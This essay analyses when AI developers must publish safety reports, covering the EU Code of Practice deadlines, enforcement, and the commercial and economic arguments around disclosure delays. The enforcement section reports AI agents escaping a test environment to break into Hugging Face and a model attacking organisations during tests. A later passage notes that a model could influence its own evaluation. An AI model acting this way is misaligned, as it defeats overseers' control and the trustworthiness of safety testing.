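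The Act places further duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. They must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Open-source models in this group lose their exemption from the documentation duty. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of that part of the Code said they had assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

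A developer places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. The Commission's examples include offering the model through an API or a cloud service, according to the law firm Freshfields. The definition doesn't require general availability, so a public preview probably counts.

The deadline depends on when a model is released in the EU, not on when it launches elsewhere. SpaceXAI gave 14 July 2026 as the date Grok 4.5 would reach the EU market, so a Model Report sent to the AI Office that day would have been on time, even though American customers had already been using the model for six days.

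### Who has promised to follow the Code?

Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as an "adequate" way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations.

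Signing still has a practical advantage, because the European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance another way.

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter contains all the reporting deadlines, so xAI has made the same promises about timing as the others.

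Meta refused to sign the Code. According to TechInformed, Meta had called it too restrictive and said it set Europe "down the wrong path". DeepSeek isn't on the Commission's list of signatories either. If Meta puts a model with systemic risk on the EU market, it must notify the Commission and meet the Act's safety duties, but it has not promised to deliver a report on release day.

A signatory that sends its Model Report late breaks the Code, but it is less clear whether the signatory also breaks the Act, since Article 53 requires documentation only on request.

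### Measure 7.7, step by step

The Code divides its commitments into numbered "measures", and Measure 7.7 sets the deadline for the Model Report. Two other steps come first. Under Measure 1.2, the developer must complete a full assessment of the model's systemic risks before placing it on the market. Under Measure 1.1, it must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and give the AI Office access within five business days of approval. If Heron, the invented model from the opening section, were its developer's first model under the Code and went on the EU market on 24 March, the developer would have to approve its framework by 10 March and give the AI Office access by about 17 March.

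The Model Report is due "by the time" the developer places the model on the market. The developer can't redact anything unless national security law requires it. It can send the report through a secure channel, or send a link if it has made the report public.

Measure 7.7 doesn't guarantee the AI Office any time to read the report before the launch, and the developer doesn't need the Office's approval. A company could send a report of several hundred pages in the morning and release the model that afternoon.

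It can also take up to 15 more business days to send the full report, on two conditions. The AI Office must consider the company to be acting in good faith, and the company must send an interim Model Report "without delay". The interim report has to contain the parts set out in Measures 7.2 and 7.5. The rest may wait:

| Part of the Model Report | Main contents | When it is due if the developer uses the extension |
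|---|---|---|
| Measure 7.1 | Description of the model and its versions, expected uses, the principles it should follow, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it gets before each conversation) | Up to 15 business days after market placement |
| Measure 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable, what would undermine that judgement, and how the company decided to proceed | Without delay |
| Measure 7.3 | Risk analysis, test methods and results, at least five random samples from each relevant test, safeguards, security, and plans for the next six months | Up to 15 business days after market placement |
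| Measure 7.4 | Available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers | Up to 15 business days after market placement |
| Measure 7.5 | Developments that materially change the risks, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow | Without delay |

During the extension, the AI Office therefore has the company's argument for releasing the model but may not have the evidence. The argument must be detailed, include the safety margins the company allowed for, and explain whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision. That is more than Google or xAI gave anyone in the first weeks after the disputed launches of 2025. But the AI Office may have to wait three weeks to find out whether the virology tests were sound, unless it makes a separate request under Article 91.

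The extension only gives the developer more time to write and deliver the report. The developer must still complete the full risk assessment, including testing, before placing the model on the market.

"Without delay" has no set number of days, and Measure 7.7 doesn't specify how or when the AI Office should judge good faith. If the Office refuses the extension after launch, the report is presumably already overdue, so a careful developer would raise the matter with the Office before release day.

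### How long are 15 business days?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, on Tuesday 25 March 2025. A period of 15 business days, counted from the next day, would have ended on Tuesday 15 April. Google published the model card one day later, on 16 April.

This compares only lengths of time and does not show that Google breached the Code. The Code didn't exist until July 2025, and its deadline applies to a confidential report for a regulator, not to a public document like Google's card. The card would also have fallen well short of a Model Report because it gave no results for dangerous capabilities.

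By the same count, OpenAI's system card for deep research came four days after the period would have ended, and the Grok 4 card came three weeks after. So the longest delay the Code allows is almost as long as the one critics attacked for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drafters could allow this delay because the AI Office should already have the interim report, whereas the public had no equivalent in spring 2025.

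### When the report goes out of date

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The examples include a material change in the model's capabilities, a serious incident or near miss, and better test methods that show the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

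When a deliberate change to a model, such as further training or new tools, calls for an update, the developer must finish the update and a new risk assessment before customers get the changed version. In other cases, it should finish within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem.

Once the company has approved an update through its own procedures, it has five business days to give the AI Office access to the revised report. The changed model could therefore reach customers up to a week before the Office sees the report. The 15-day extension is also available for updates.

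If a model is among the developer's most capable on the market, the AI Office should also get an updated report at least every six months. The developer can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model under the Code's criteria.

Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines. A developer must report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These first reports cover what happened and what the developer is doing about it, and can leave the analysis of causes for later.

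### Is there a date for the public summary?

Measure 10.2 sets no date for publication. Signatories promise to publish a summary of each Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary should describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards. Companies may remove material that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

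The Code sets no deadline for publishing the summary. This looks deliberate, because it sets limits in days, weeks or months for several other documents. There is still a reasonable argument for publishing promptly. The Code asks signatories to interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, and a summary that would help users or outside researchers do this is most useful when people start using the model. However, this argument doesn't establish a specific date.

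The condition at the start of Measure 10.2 may matter more than the missing date, because a company could decide that publication isn't necessary and publish nothing. It also needn't publish a summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. This exemption resembles OpenAI's reason for not writing a system card for GPT-4.1, which was that the model wasn't at the frontier. Under the Code, though, the company would have to justify such a claim in its Model Report, so at least the AI Office could check it.

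The gap may make little practical difference to American companies. SB 53 already requires those it covers to publish a report by release day, and that report could also serve as the European summary. The gap matters more for a company that sells in Europe but falls outside the American laws.

### What has the Commission done with its powers?

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office worked with companies to help them comply, according to EUbusiness. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself, order changes and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

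Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but this must be wrong, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

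Mondaq describes one set of requests to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data, and another about safety, security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. Recipients of the second set included developers of some of the most advanced models.

More questions followed a series of incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed that Claude attacked three organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

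ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. She said the companies had been reporting incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the AI Office asked how many incidents had taken place, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

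In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Act may be hard to apply because it exempts some research and the agents escaped during testing. In October, Constantin (2026) had noted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

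None of this is known to involve a late Model Report. Every signatory may have reported on time, or the AI Office may have settled any delays privately. Outsiders can't tell, because they see neither the reports nor the dates they arrived. The AI Office could publish the date it received each report without revealing the contents, which would make punctuality as easy to check as it is in California.

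A punctual report is also of limited use if the AI Office can't check its contents. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the Office still depends on developers to define safety and what counts as a conclusive test. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, calls for the capacity to verify what companies declare about their computing use and test results. In 2025, the chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

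The AI Office has since gained a scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. In its *Call for participants*, the Commission also asks for expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Martino Lena writes that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the companies. Such teams could see test results before a launch, when the Code doesn't yet require the developer to submit its Model Report.

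## Why do developers release first and publish later?

When a model is ready to launch and its safety report isn't, the developer can delay the model, publish a shorter report, or launch without one. Companies that chose the last option in 2025 explained it in a sentence or two, so the fuller arguments for it come from statements by executives, officials and security groups about speed, testing and secrecy. Waiting does put a developer at a disadvantage, which can be large for a leading model. But most of these arguments are better reasons for a shorter report or a later launch than for publishing nothing on launch day.

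### How much does a three-week wait cost?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the competitive pressure in remarks to Wired, quoted by Transformer. He thought Anthropic had probably done the right thing by holding back early on, which let OpenAI start the race with ChatGPT, but he called the decision costly and a one-off. If rivals release more capable models while Anthropic waits, he said, "We’re just going to lose and stop existing as a company."

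Amodei was talking about holding back a product, not about finishing a report, and his company publishes its reports at release. But delaying a release until the report is finished has the same commercial cost.

Epoch AI's data can be used to estimate how much of its lead a developer would lose by delaying a release. Epoch combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index and tracks which model has the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. The median lead in that period was about seven weeks. Holding back a new leading model for 22 days, the time Google took to publish its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would use up 45% of a median lead (22 of 49 days), and a six-day delay would use up 12%.

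For Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, the cost would have been higher still. By Epoch AI's count, OpenAI's o1 led for 98 days, until 25 March 2025, when Google released its model. The next model in Epoch AI's list of record scores is OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April. Google published its model card that same day. If it had held the model until the card was ready, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have launched alongside o3 and never led the index at all. (The list dates Google's model to 31 March, which would make its lead even shorter.)

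These numbers have several limitations. Epoch AI calculated the leads in hindsight, and it revises old scores slightly as it adds benchmarks, so customers at the time may have seen a different ranking. It also counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 and o3 scored 147.1, but their ranges of plausible scores overlap. Counting only clear differences would make several of the leads longer. The last lead, held by GPT-5.5 Pro, hadn't ended when Epoch AI measured it.

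Epoch AI also counts leads by model, so a company's own next model can end one. OpenAI's o3 lost the lead to o3-pro in June 2025, followed by GPT-5 in August and GPT-5 Pro in October, and no other company took the lead until Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. OpenAI therefore led continuously for almost 31 weeks, and 22 days is only 10% of that. Leading an index also doesn't guarantee sales, because customers care about price and reliability too, and many won't rebuild their software every seven weeks. A developer in second place has no lead to lose, although it can still fall further behind.

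The assumption that the report needs 22 days is the bigger problem. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, and the card it eventually published was six pages long. If Google's staff could have written those six pages in three days, delaying the release until then would have used about 6% of a typical lead. A developer that starts writing early enough may not have to wait at all. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete in the same market, have published on release day, and Anthropic's card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long.

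Developers have also accepted longer delays when they thought the risk justified them. In May 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a post about updates to the series, introduced Deep Think, a mode in which the model considers several hypotheses before it answers. Google gave it to trusted testers first and delayed general release to run more frontier safety evaluations and consult more safety experts because, it said, Deep Think was "defining the frontier". Google therefore treated being ahead as a reason to wait, although the competitive argument implies that the leading developer has the most to lose by waiting.

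Google called Deep Think "experimental", as it had Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, so a company can evidently finish the safety work before an experimental release. The comparison is imperfect because Deep Think was an addition to a model already on the market, and Google had less to lose by holding it back than by holding back a new model.

OpenAI also stopped some training of its latest models after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. Because this pause followed a serious incident, it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would pause to complete safety documentation. It does show that a leading developer can stop some training temporarily and stay in business.

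### Would a rule for every developer remove the penalty?

Competition is a stronger argument against one developer delaying a release until its safety report is ready than against all developers doing so. In its 2025 comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy in California, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit that works on civil rights in technology, called voluntary promises of transparency "inherently unstable" because a company's willingness to keep them can change with its business incentives.

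The Center expects those incentives to get worse as models improve. A more capable model may earn more, so each day of delay costs more. It may also have more dangerous capabilities, so publishing its test results could damage the company's reputation more. If so, developers will be most tempted to publish late for the models that outsiders most need information about. A record of publishing on time for weaker models is then only modest evidence that a company will do the same for stronger ones.

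If a rule made every developer wait 22 days between finishing a model and releasing it, none would lose its place to a rival that skipped the report. Every launch would move back by the same amount, so a typical lead would still last seven weeks. The delays wouldn't accumulate across models, because staff could work on the next one during the wait. Each company would still give up some early revenue.

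This works only if the rule covers the rivals that matter and the delays are similar. A rule that requires publication by release day, as California's does, delays companies that write slowly the most, which gives them a reason to get faster. Developers outside the rule could gain ground, though three weeks wouldn't have been enough for some of them to catch up in mid-2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on Epoch AI's index, while Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 153.2. Epoch AI puts progress at the frontier since September 2024 at 14 points a year, so that gap represents about seven months.

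The rule also needs a penalty large enough to deter developers. California's maximum fine is so small relative to a large developer's revenue that a company could treat it as a minor launch expense, and the bad publicity might matter more.

### What do users lose while they wait?

Even if every company waited to release its models until the safety reports were ready, people would get each new model later. A doctor, programmer or security team that could use a better model in March loses a month's use of it if it arrives in April. US Vice President JD Vance came close to making this argument at the Paris summit in February 2025. Nolan and Kahn report him as saying that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety and that AI was an opportunity the administration would not squander. He was speaking about regulation in general, not about when companies publish reports, but his point applies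 here.

Delaying a release loses users less than the full value of the new model, because they can keep using the old one. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances by about 0.8 points in 22 days. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored roughly two points higher than o1, so holding it back would have left users with a model two points worse for three weeks, and the uncertainty about a single score is often larger than that. However, an average can hide a jump in one field. If a new model were the first that could reliably find a certain kind of software flaw, three weeks might matter a great deal to both defenders and attackers.

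Users lose nothing if the report is ready at launch, or if the developer publishes what it has and adds to it later.

### Can an accurate report be ready by launch day?

A developer may still be training the model a few weeks before launch, and further training can make earlier test results out of date. A report written too early might therefore describe a version that nobody ends up using. Google made a similar argument in 2025 when it told Fortune that its fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to wait for the final version.

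This is a good reason not to publish a complete report weeks before release, but a weaker reason to publish one weeks after. By launch day the developer has chosen a version to launch, and the report can describe it. People are using that version even if the company plans to replace it in June. The May 2025 post links to an "updated" model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google had revised the card within about five weeks of first publishing it, and before the model was generally available. It could have published a dated first version in March and revised that one too.

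Developers can also reduce the problem by testing throughout training, as Anthropic does. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. It then used the highest score from any snapshot on each test in its final capability assessment. This method may overstate the danger of the released model, but it makes the assessment less dependent on last-minute tests.

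#### How much time do testers get?

Testing the final version of a model takes time, and developers have allowed less of it. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), Investing.com's summary of the story, attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests and fewer resources. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days for o3.

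City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes someone who was then testing the new model as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies were "all in a rush" and that no law required them to tell the public what their models could do.

Some of the complaints were about which model OpenAI had tested. Developers can find out how dangerous a model could become by training it further on specialist material, such as biology data, and then testing it again. This is slow and expensive, and according to The Decoder, OpenAI did it only for older, less capable models. A former technical employee also objected to testing intermediate checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said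 automation had made testing more efficient and that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The contrast between six months of testing and a few days probably exaggerates the change, because OpenAI had far less experience testing such models when it evaluated GPT-4, and automated tests are faster. But automation helps least with the slow work that testers said was missing, such as custom training and consulting outside experts. Even completed tests can fail to show how capable a model might be at most. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, it found that the model was no more capable on its tasks than the best public model it had tested, but it couldn't confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

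OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, with a system card five days after the Financial Times story. OpenAI reported in the card that neither model had reached the High threshold in any of its three risk categories. It published the card on time, but if the newspaper's sources were right, it had rushed the testing.

Anthropic described similar pressure in its system card for Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Its staff had used the new model to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledged that a model with bad aims could use such access to influence its own evaluation. It didn't think this was a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams short of time might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

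Some of the remaining judgements are also hard to speed up. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most tests for Anthropic to rule out, from its scores alone, that it could replace a junior researcher, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully do the job, although some thought it might with better tools.

This evidence supports a stronger version of the accuracy argument than the one Google gave. If the launch date is fixed, writing the report takes staff time away from testing, so a strict deadline could lead developers to publish on time but rush the tests. A later deadline would free some of that time, but it would also mean that the developer was still running safety tests after releasing the model. This is the late testing described in the opening section, and it is a worse failure than late publication. A developer that needs more time to test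 should delay the launch.

The deadline may also discourage developers from cutting tests. The Center for Democracy & Technology argues that developers will be more reluctant to skip important tests if they have to admit it publicly. This works only if the report lists what the developer left out. If a model card gives only the final risk ratings, readers can't tell whether testing took a weekend or a month.

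Anthropic's handling of Opus 4.6 suggests a compromise, in which a developer publishes its main findings at launch and tells readers what is still missing. Anthropic released a long system card with the model and promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model "shortly after". It later published this as the *Sabotage Risk Report*. The card describes that report as already prepared, so Anthropic wasn't waiting for more test results.

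### Do early users make the report better?

People who use a model for real work find faults that testers miss, because no test team can try everything that millions of people will type. When xAI released Grok 4, for example, users noticed within about a day that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before giving its own. A report published a month after launch could include the faults users found, which the developer could only predict on launch day. Google wrote in its May 2025 post that it was still improving Gemini 2.5 Pro in response to user feedback.

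When Sandra Wachter compared AI with cars and planes, she objected to something close to relying on users to find faults after launch. A company can publish its own results at launch and later add what users discover. Early users would also search more efficiently if they knew which faults the developer had already found.

Feedback is also a poor source of evidence on the most serious risks. Users have reason to complain about a wrong answer or an offensive joke, but someone who gets useful help with a biological weapon will keep quiet. The developer might catch that person by monitoring use of the model, but it would learn little about the danger by waiting for comments. Where outside feedback is useful before a wide release, developers can get it from a limited group of testers, as Google did for Deep Think.

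### Does every model need a full report?

OpenAI didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because the company didn't consider it a frontier model. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which generally wants more disclosure, accepts part of this reasoning. It notes that developers increasingly release frequent small updates, and that a single update may not be significant enough to need its own card. Writing a long report on a slight change in a model's tone would take time that staff could use to test more dangerous models.

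But small changes to a model add up, and the Center suggests that developers update their reports at regular intervals as well as publishing one with each major release. Regular updates would cover a model that had changed a good deal over six months without any single change being large enough to count as a major release.

Whether a model is at the frontier can depend on which model it is compared with. GPT-4.1 scored 137.5 on Epoch AI's index, about five points below o1, which was already on the market, so OpenAI had reason to say that GPT-4.1 wasn't at the frontier. But it also scored about eight points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, the model it was meant to improve on. Epoch AI estimates that models that don't reason step by step improve by six points a year, so GPT-4.1 made more than a year's progress in one release.

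Proportionality is a reason to write a shorter report, which should take less time. A developer that thinks a model needs only two pages therefore has less excuse for publishing late than one that is writing a long report.

### Would publication help attackers or rivals?

The Hacking Policy Council, a group that works on cybersecurity policy, advised against requiring AI developers to share red-teaming results with the government. Transformer reported in March 2025 that the Council thought this could "inadvertently create significant security risks". Publishing the results would presumably be riskier, because anyone could use a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards to do the same.

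This conflicts with what outside experts need. The Center for Democracy & Technology wants developers to give enough scientific detail for independent experts to criticise and repeat their tests, and considers a bare rating of "low" or "medium" to be of limited value. A developer can't always meet both demands in a public document.

Most dangerous details will be just as dangerous in a month, so they justify leaving those details out permanently, not delaying the whole report. Delay makes more sense for a weakness that the developer is about to fix. Even then, the developer can withhold the method of exploiting the weakness until it is fixed and still publish the risk ratings, the list of tests and the reasons for release. Attackers can start looking for the same weakness as soon as they have the model, with or without a report.

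Commercial secrets can also lose their value quickly. If a typical lead lasts seven weeks, a company that keeps a new technique private for two months may already have gained most of the benefit. That could justify a delay in describing how it trained the model. It is a much weaker reason to delay safety results, because rivals learn little about how to build the model from its score on a virology test, and they can buy access on launch day and run many of the same tests themselves.

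## What is lost when the report comes late?

A safety report is useful to its readers only if it can change what they do. If the report comes three weeks late, a company that would have bought the model anyway loses nothing, but one that would have chosen a rival after reading it may already have built its product on the wrong model. The loss from a delay therefore depends on who makes decisions in the first weeks after release and which of those decisions they can reverse.

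### Who decides what in the first weeks?

Users decide whether to try the model and what to trust it with. If an attacker steals a user's confidential file, canceling the subscription doesn't undo the theft. Subscribers to OpenAI's deep research ran that risk for three weeks before OpenAI published its prompt-injection results.

Companies choose which model to build on and which protections to add. They can change their minds later, but switching gets more expensive as they write more software around the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer's account of its risks and safeguards shows other companies in the supply chain which safety measures they need to add or change. For example, a customer that had seen GPT-4.1's low StrongReject score in April 2025 could have put its own filter in front of the model.

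A late report can delay outside researchers' decisions about which models to examine and which tests to run. It can also prevent them from checking the results. If the developer replaces the preview version before publishing the report, nobody outside can rerun the tests on the version it describes.

Governments decide whether to buy the model, test it, warn people about it or investigate its developer. Some people who never use the model also have decisions to make. A bank's security team, for instance, may want to fix known flaws faster once it learns that anyone can rent a model as good as Grok 4.5 at reproducing them.

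The developer decides whether to launch and, later, whether to add safeguards or withdraw the model. It has its test results whether or not it publishes them, so a late report affects these decisions mainly by changing the developer's incentives.

How much anyone can undo also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can add a filter overnight or switch the model off, but once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds that developers of such models often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with them. A warning that comes three weeks late may not reach the people who have copies, and anyone who wants to misuse the model can ignore it.

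### What would a 22-day delay cost?

A simple formula gives a rough estimate:

Loss = decisions made before the report × share of them that the report would have changed × cost of each wrong decision

Suppose that 1,000 companies adopt Heron, the invented model from the opening section, in its first 60 days: 400 in the first week, 300 in the next 15 days and 300 in the remaining 38. Suppose also that the report would have led 5% of them to choose differently, and that each wrong choice costs $20,000. All these numbers are invented.

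If the report comes out on day 22, 700 companies have already decided and 35 of them have chosen wrongly, which costs $700,000. If it comes out on day 60, the loss is $1 million.

This treats every wrong choice as permanent. If companies can correct their choices as soon as they read the report, the cost depends on how long they wait for it. Suppose a wrong choice costs $200 a day until the company corrects it. With a 22-day lag, the companies that adopted Heron in the first week wait 19 days on average and the next group waits 8, for a total of 10,000 days. The 5% that chose wrongly account for 500 of those days, at a cost of $100,000.

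| Disclosure lag | Companies that decided without the report | Wrong choices | Loss if choices are permanent | Loss if companies can correct them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 22 days | 700 | 35 | $700,000 | $100,000 |
| 60 days | 1,000 | 50 | $1,000,000 | $424,500 |

When choices are permanent, most of the loss comes early. A six-day delay, like the one for Grok 4.5, would cost about $343,000, almost half as much as a 22-day delay. When companies can correct their choices, the loss starts small and grows faster than the delay. A 60-day delay is 2.7 times as long as a 22-day delay but costs more than four times as much. A developer that has missed release day therefore still has good reason to publish quickly if it runs the model on its own servers, but if it has released the weights, it may be too late to prevent most of the harm.

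The result depends heavily on the 5% figure, which is a guess. If the report would have changed only one decision in a thousand, a 22-day delay would cost $14,000 in the permanent case, and few people would think a loss that small justifies a regulation.

An average cost can also hide a rare disaster. If one wrong decision in 10,000 caused $1 billion of damage, that would add $100,000, five times the original figure, to the expected cost of each wrong decision. For dangerous capabilities, the estimate therefore depends mostly on a probability that nobody knows well.

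The formula also assumes that reports lead to better decisions. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Offenders who want to generate child sexual abuse material can use model cards to find poorly protected models, just as honest users can use them to find well-protected ones. Keeping this information from offenders for longer benefits everyone else, although offenders can also find a weak model by trying several.

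### Does the deadline affect the testing?

A developer whose report is due on release day must either finish the tests by then or admit publicly that it hasn't. If the report is due later, the developer has to divide its staff between the remaining tests and work on the next model, and outsiders may never learn that the tests were unfinished at launch.

Writing the report can also make a company stop and think. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM* calls documenting child-safety measures "a natural pause point" for developers to assess their safeguards, and cites research suggesting that people think harder about ethics when they fill in a model card. But it also warns that disclosure is effective only if deployment depends on having the safeguards, and developers can still release models without them. A report written three weeks after launch is even weaker, because if its writers discover a gap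 in the safeguards, the company would have to withdraw a product that customers are using, which is a much harder decision than postponing a launch.

A late report also lets the developer write with hindsight. By day 22, it knows which faults users have found, which results journalists are asking about and how rivals have scored. It can choose comparisons to suit, or drop an unflattering test that nobody has mentioned. For example, users had found faults in Grok 4 about six weeks before the date on xAI's model card. Nothing suggests that xAI tailored the card to what they found, but readers of a late report can't rule this out. A release-day report can be selective too, but the developer must choose its contents before knowing how the public will react.

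*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for how to report AI tests, would make hindsight easier to detect. It proposes a timeline from running each test to releasing the result, including who saw the result at each stage. It also covers "file-drawer" risks, the chance that somebody ran a test and never reported it. With those dates, a reader could tell whether a developer knew about a fault before launch or learned of it from users.

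Bommasani and colleagues expect public risk assessments to also affect competition if outsiders verify them. A company with worse safety practices than its rivals would then stand out, which could produce a "race to the top". This pressure works best while customers are still comparing models. A typical leading model keeps its lead for about seven weeks, so a report published 60 days after release often describes a model that customers are already replacing.

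### Should readers take a missing report as bad news?

Economists have a well-known argument that silence is always bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a monopolist who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. The seller knows how many apples each box contains and can't lie about it, but can keep quiet or be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, if the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller can foresee this, and so does best to give the exact number.

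Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches a similar result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts a strategy of "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman hides is very unfavourable. The salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

Both results depend on strict conditions. Grossman assumes that buyers know the seller has the information, and that the seller can communicate it and others can verify it at almost no cost. Milgrom assumes costless communication and a buyer who notices when something is missing. If AI met these conditions, nobody would need a publication deadline, because developers with good safety results would publish on release day and customers would assume the worst about the other developers.

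Later economists asked what happens when these conditions fail. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) summarises the two main answers. The first, which Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia began developing in the early 1980s, is that disclosure costs the company something, for instance because rivals learn from it. The second comes from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, in which Dye (1985) asked why managers would withhold information, such as an earnings forecast, that affects the share price but not the company's future earnings. In his approach, outsiders don't know whether a silent manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can pretend to have none.

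To see how much each change matters, suppose many developers each have one model, with safety scores spread evenly from 0 (most dangerous) to 100 (safest). Each developer earns points equal to the safety score customers believe its model has.

- If publishing is free and everyone has results, only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing. Customers treat silence as a score of 0.
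- If publishing costs 10 points, developers with scores below 20 stay silent. Customers treat silence as a score of 10, the average of that group.
- If publishing is free but a quarter of developers have no results and can't prove it, the others hide any score below about 33. Half of the silent developers are then hiding something and half are not, and customers treat silence as a score of about 33.

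In all three cases, readers who see no report infer a score below the average of 50, but in the last case they infer one only moderately below it. A developer that scored 5 can then raise readers' estimate of its score by 28 points by pretending that it hasn't finished its tests.

#### Why the worst news might come latest

The cost of publishing can also fall over time, for example once rivals discover a secret for themselves. Zhu notes in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of university slides, that a falling cost would lower the threshold for disclosure and could connect Verrecchia's model to the delays other researchers have found in company accounts. If the cost in the example fell from 10 points to 4 after two months, the threshold would fall from 20 to 8. Developers with scores between 8 and 20 would then publish late, so late reports would describe worse models than prompt reports would. Deep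 research fits this pattern, since its late card was the first in which OpenAI rated a model Medium for cybersecurity. But that is a single case, and OpenAI had told the public about the overall Medium rating the day after launch.

Readers can even judge a partial report more favorably when it comes late. *Not Only What But also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011), a preliminary draft, extends Dye's model to two periods and two pieces of information. In this model, investors value a company more highly if it discloses one piece late than if it discloses the same piece early.

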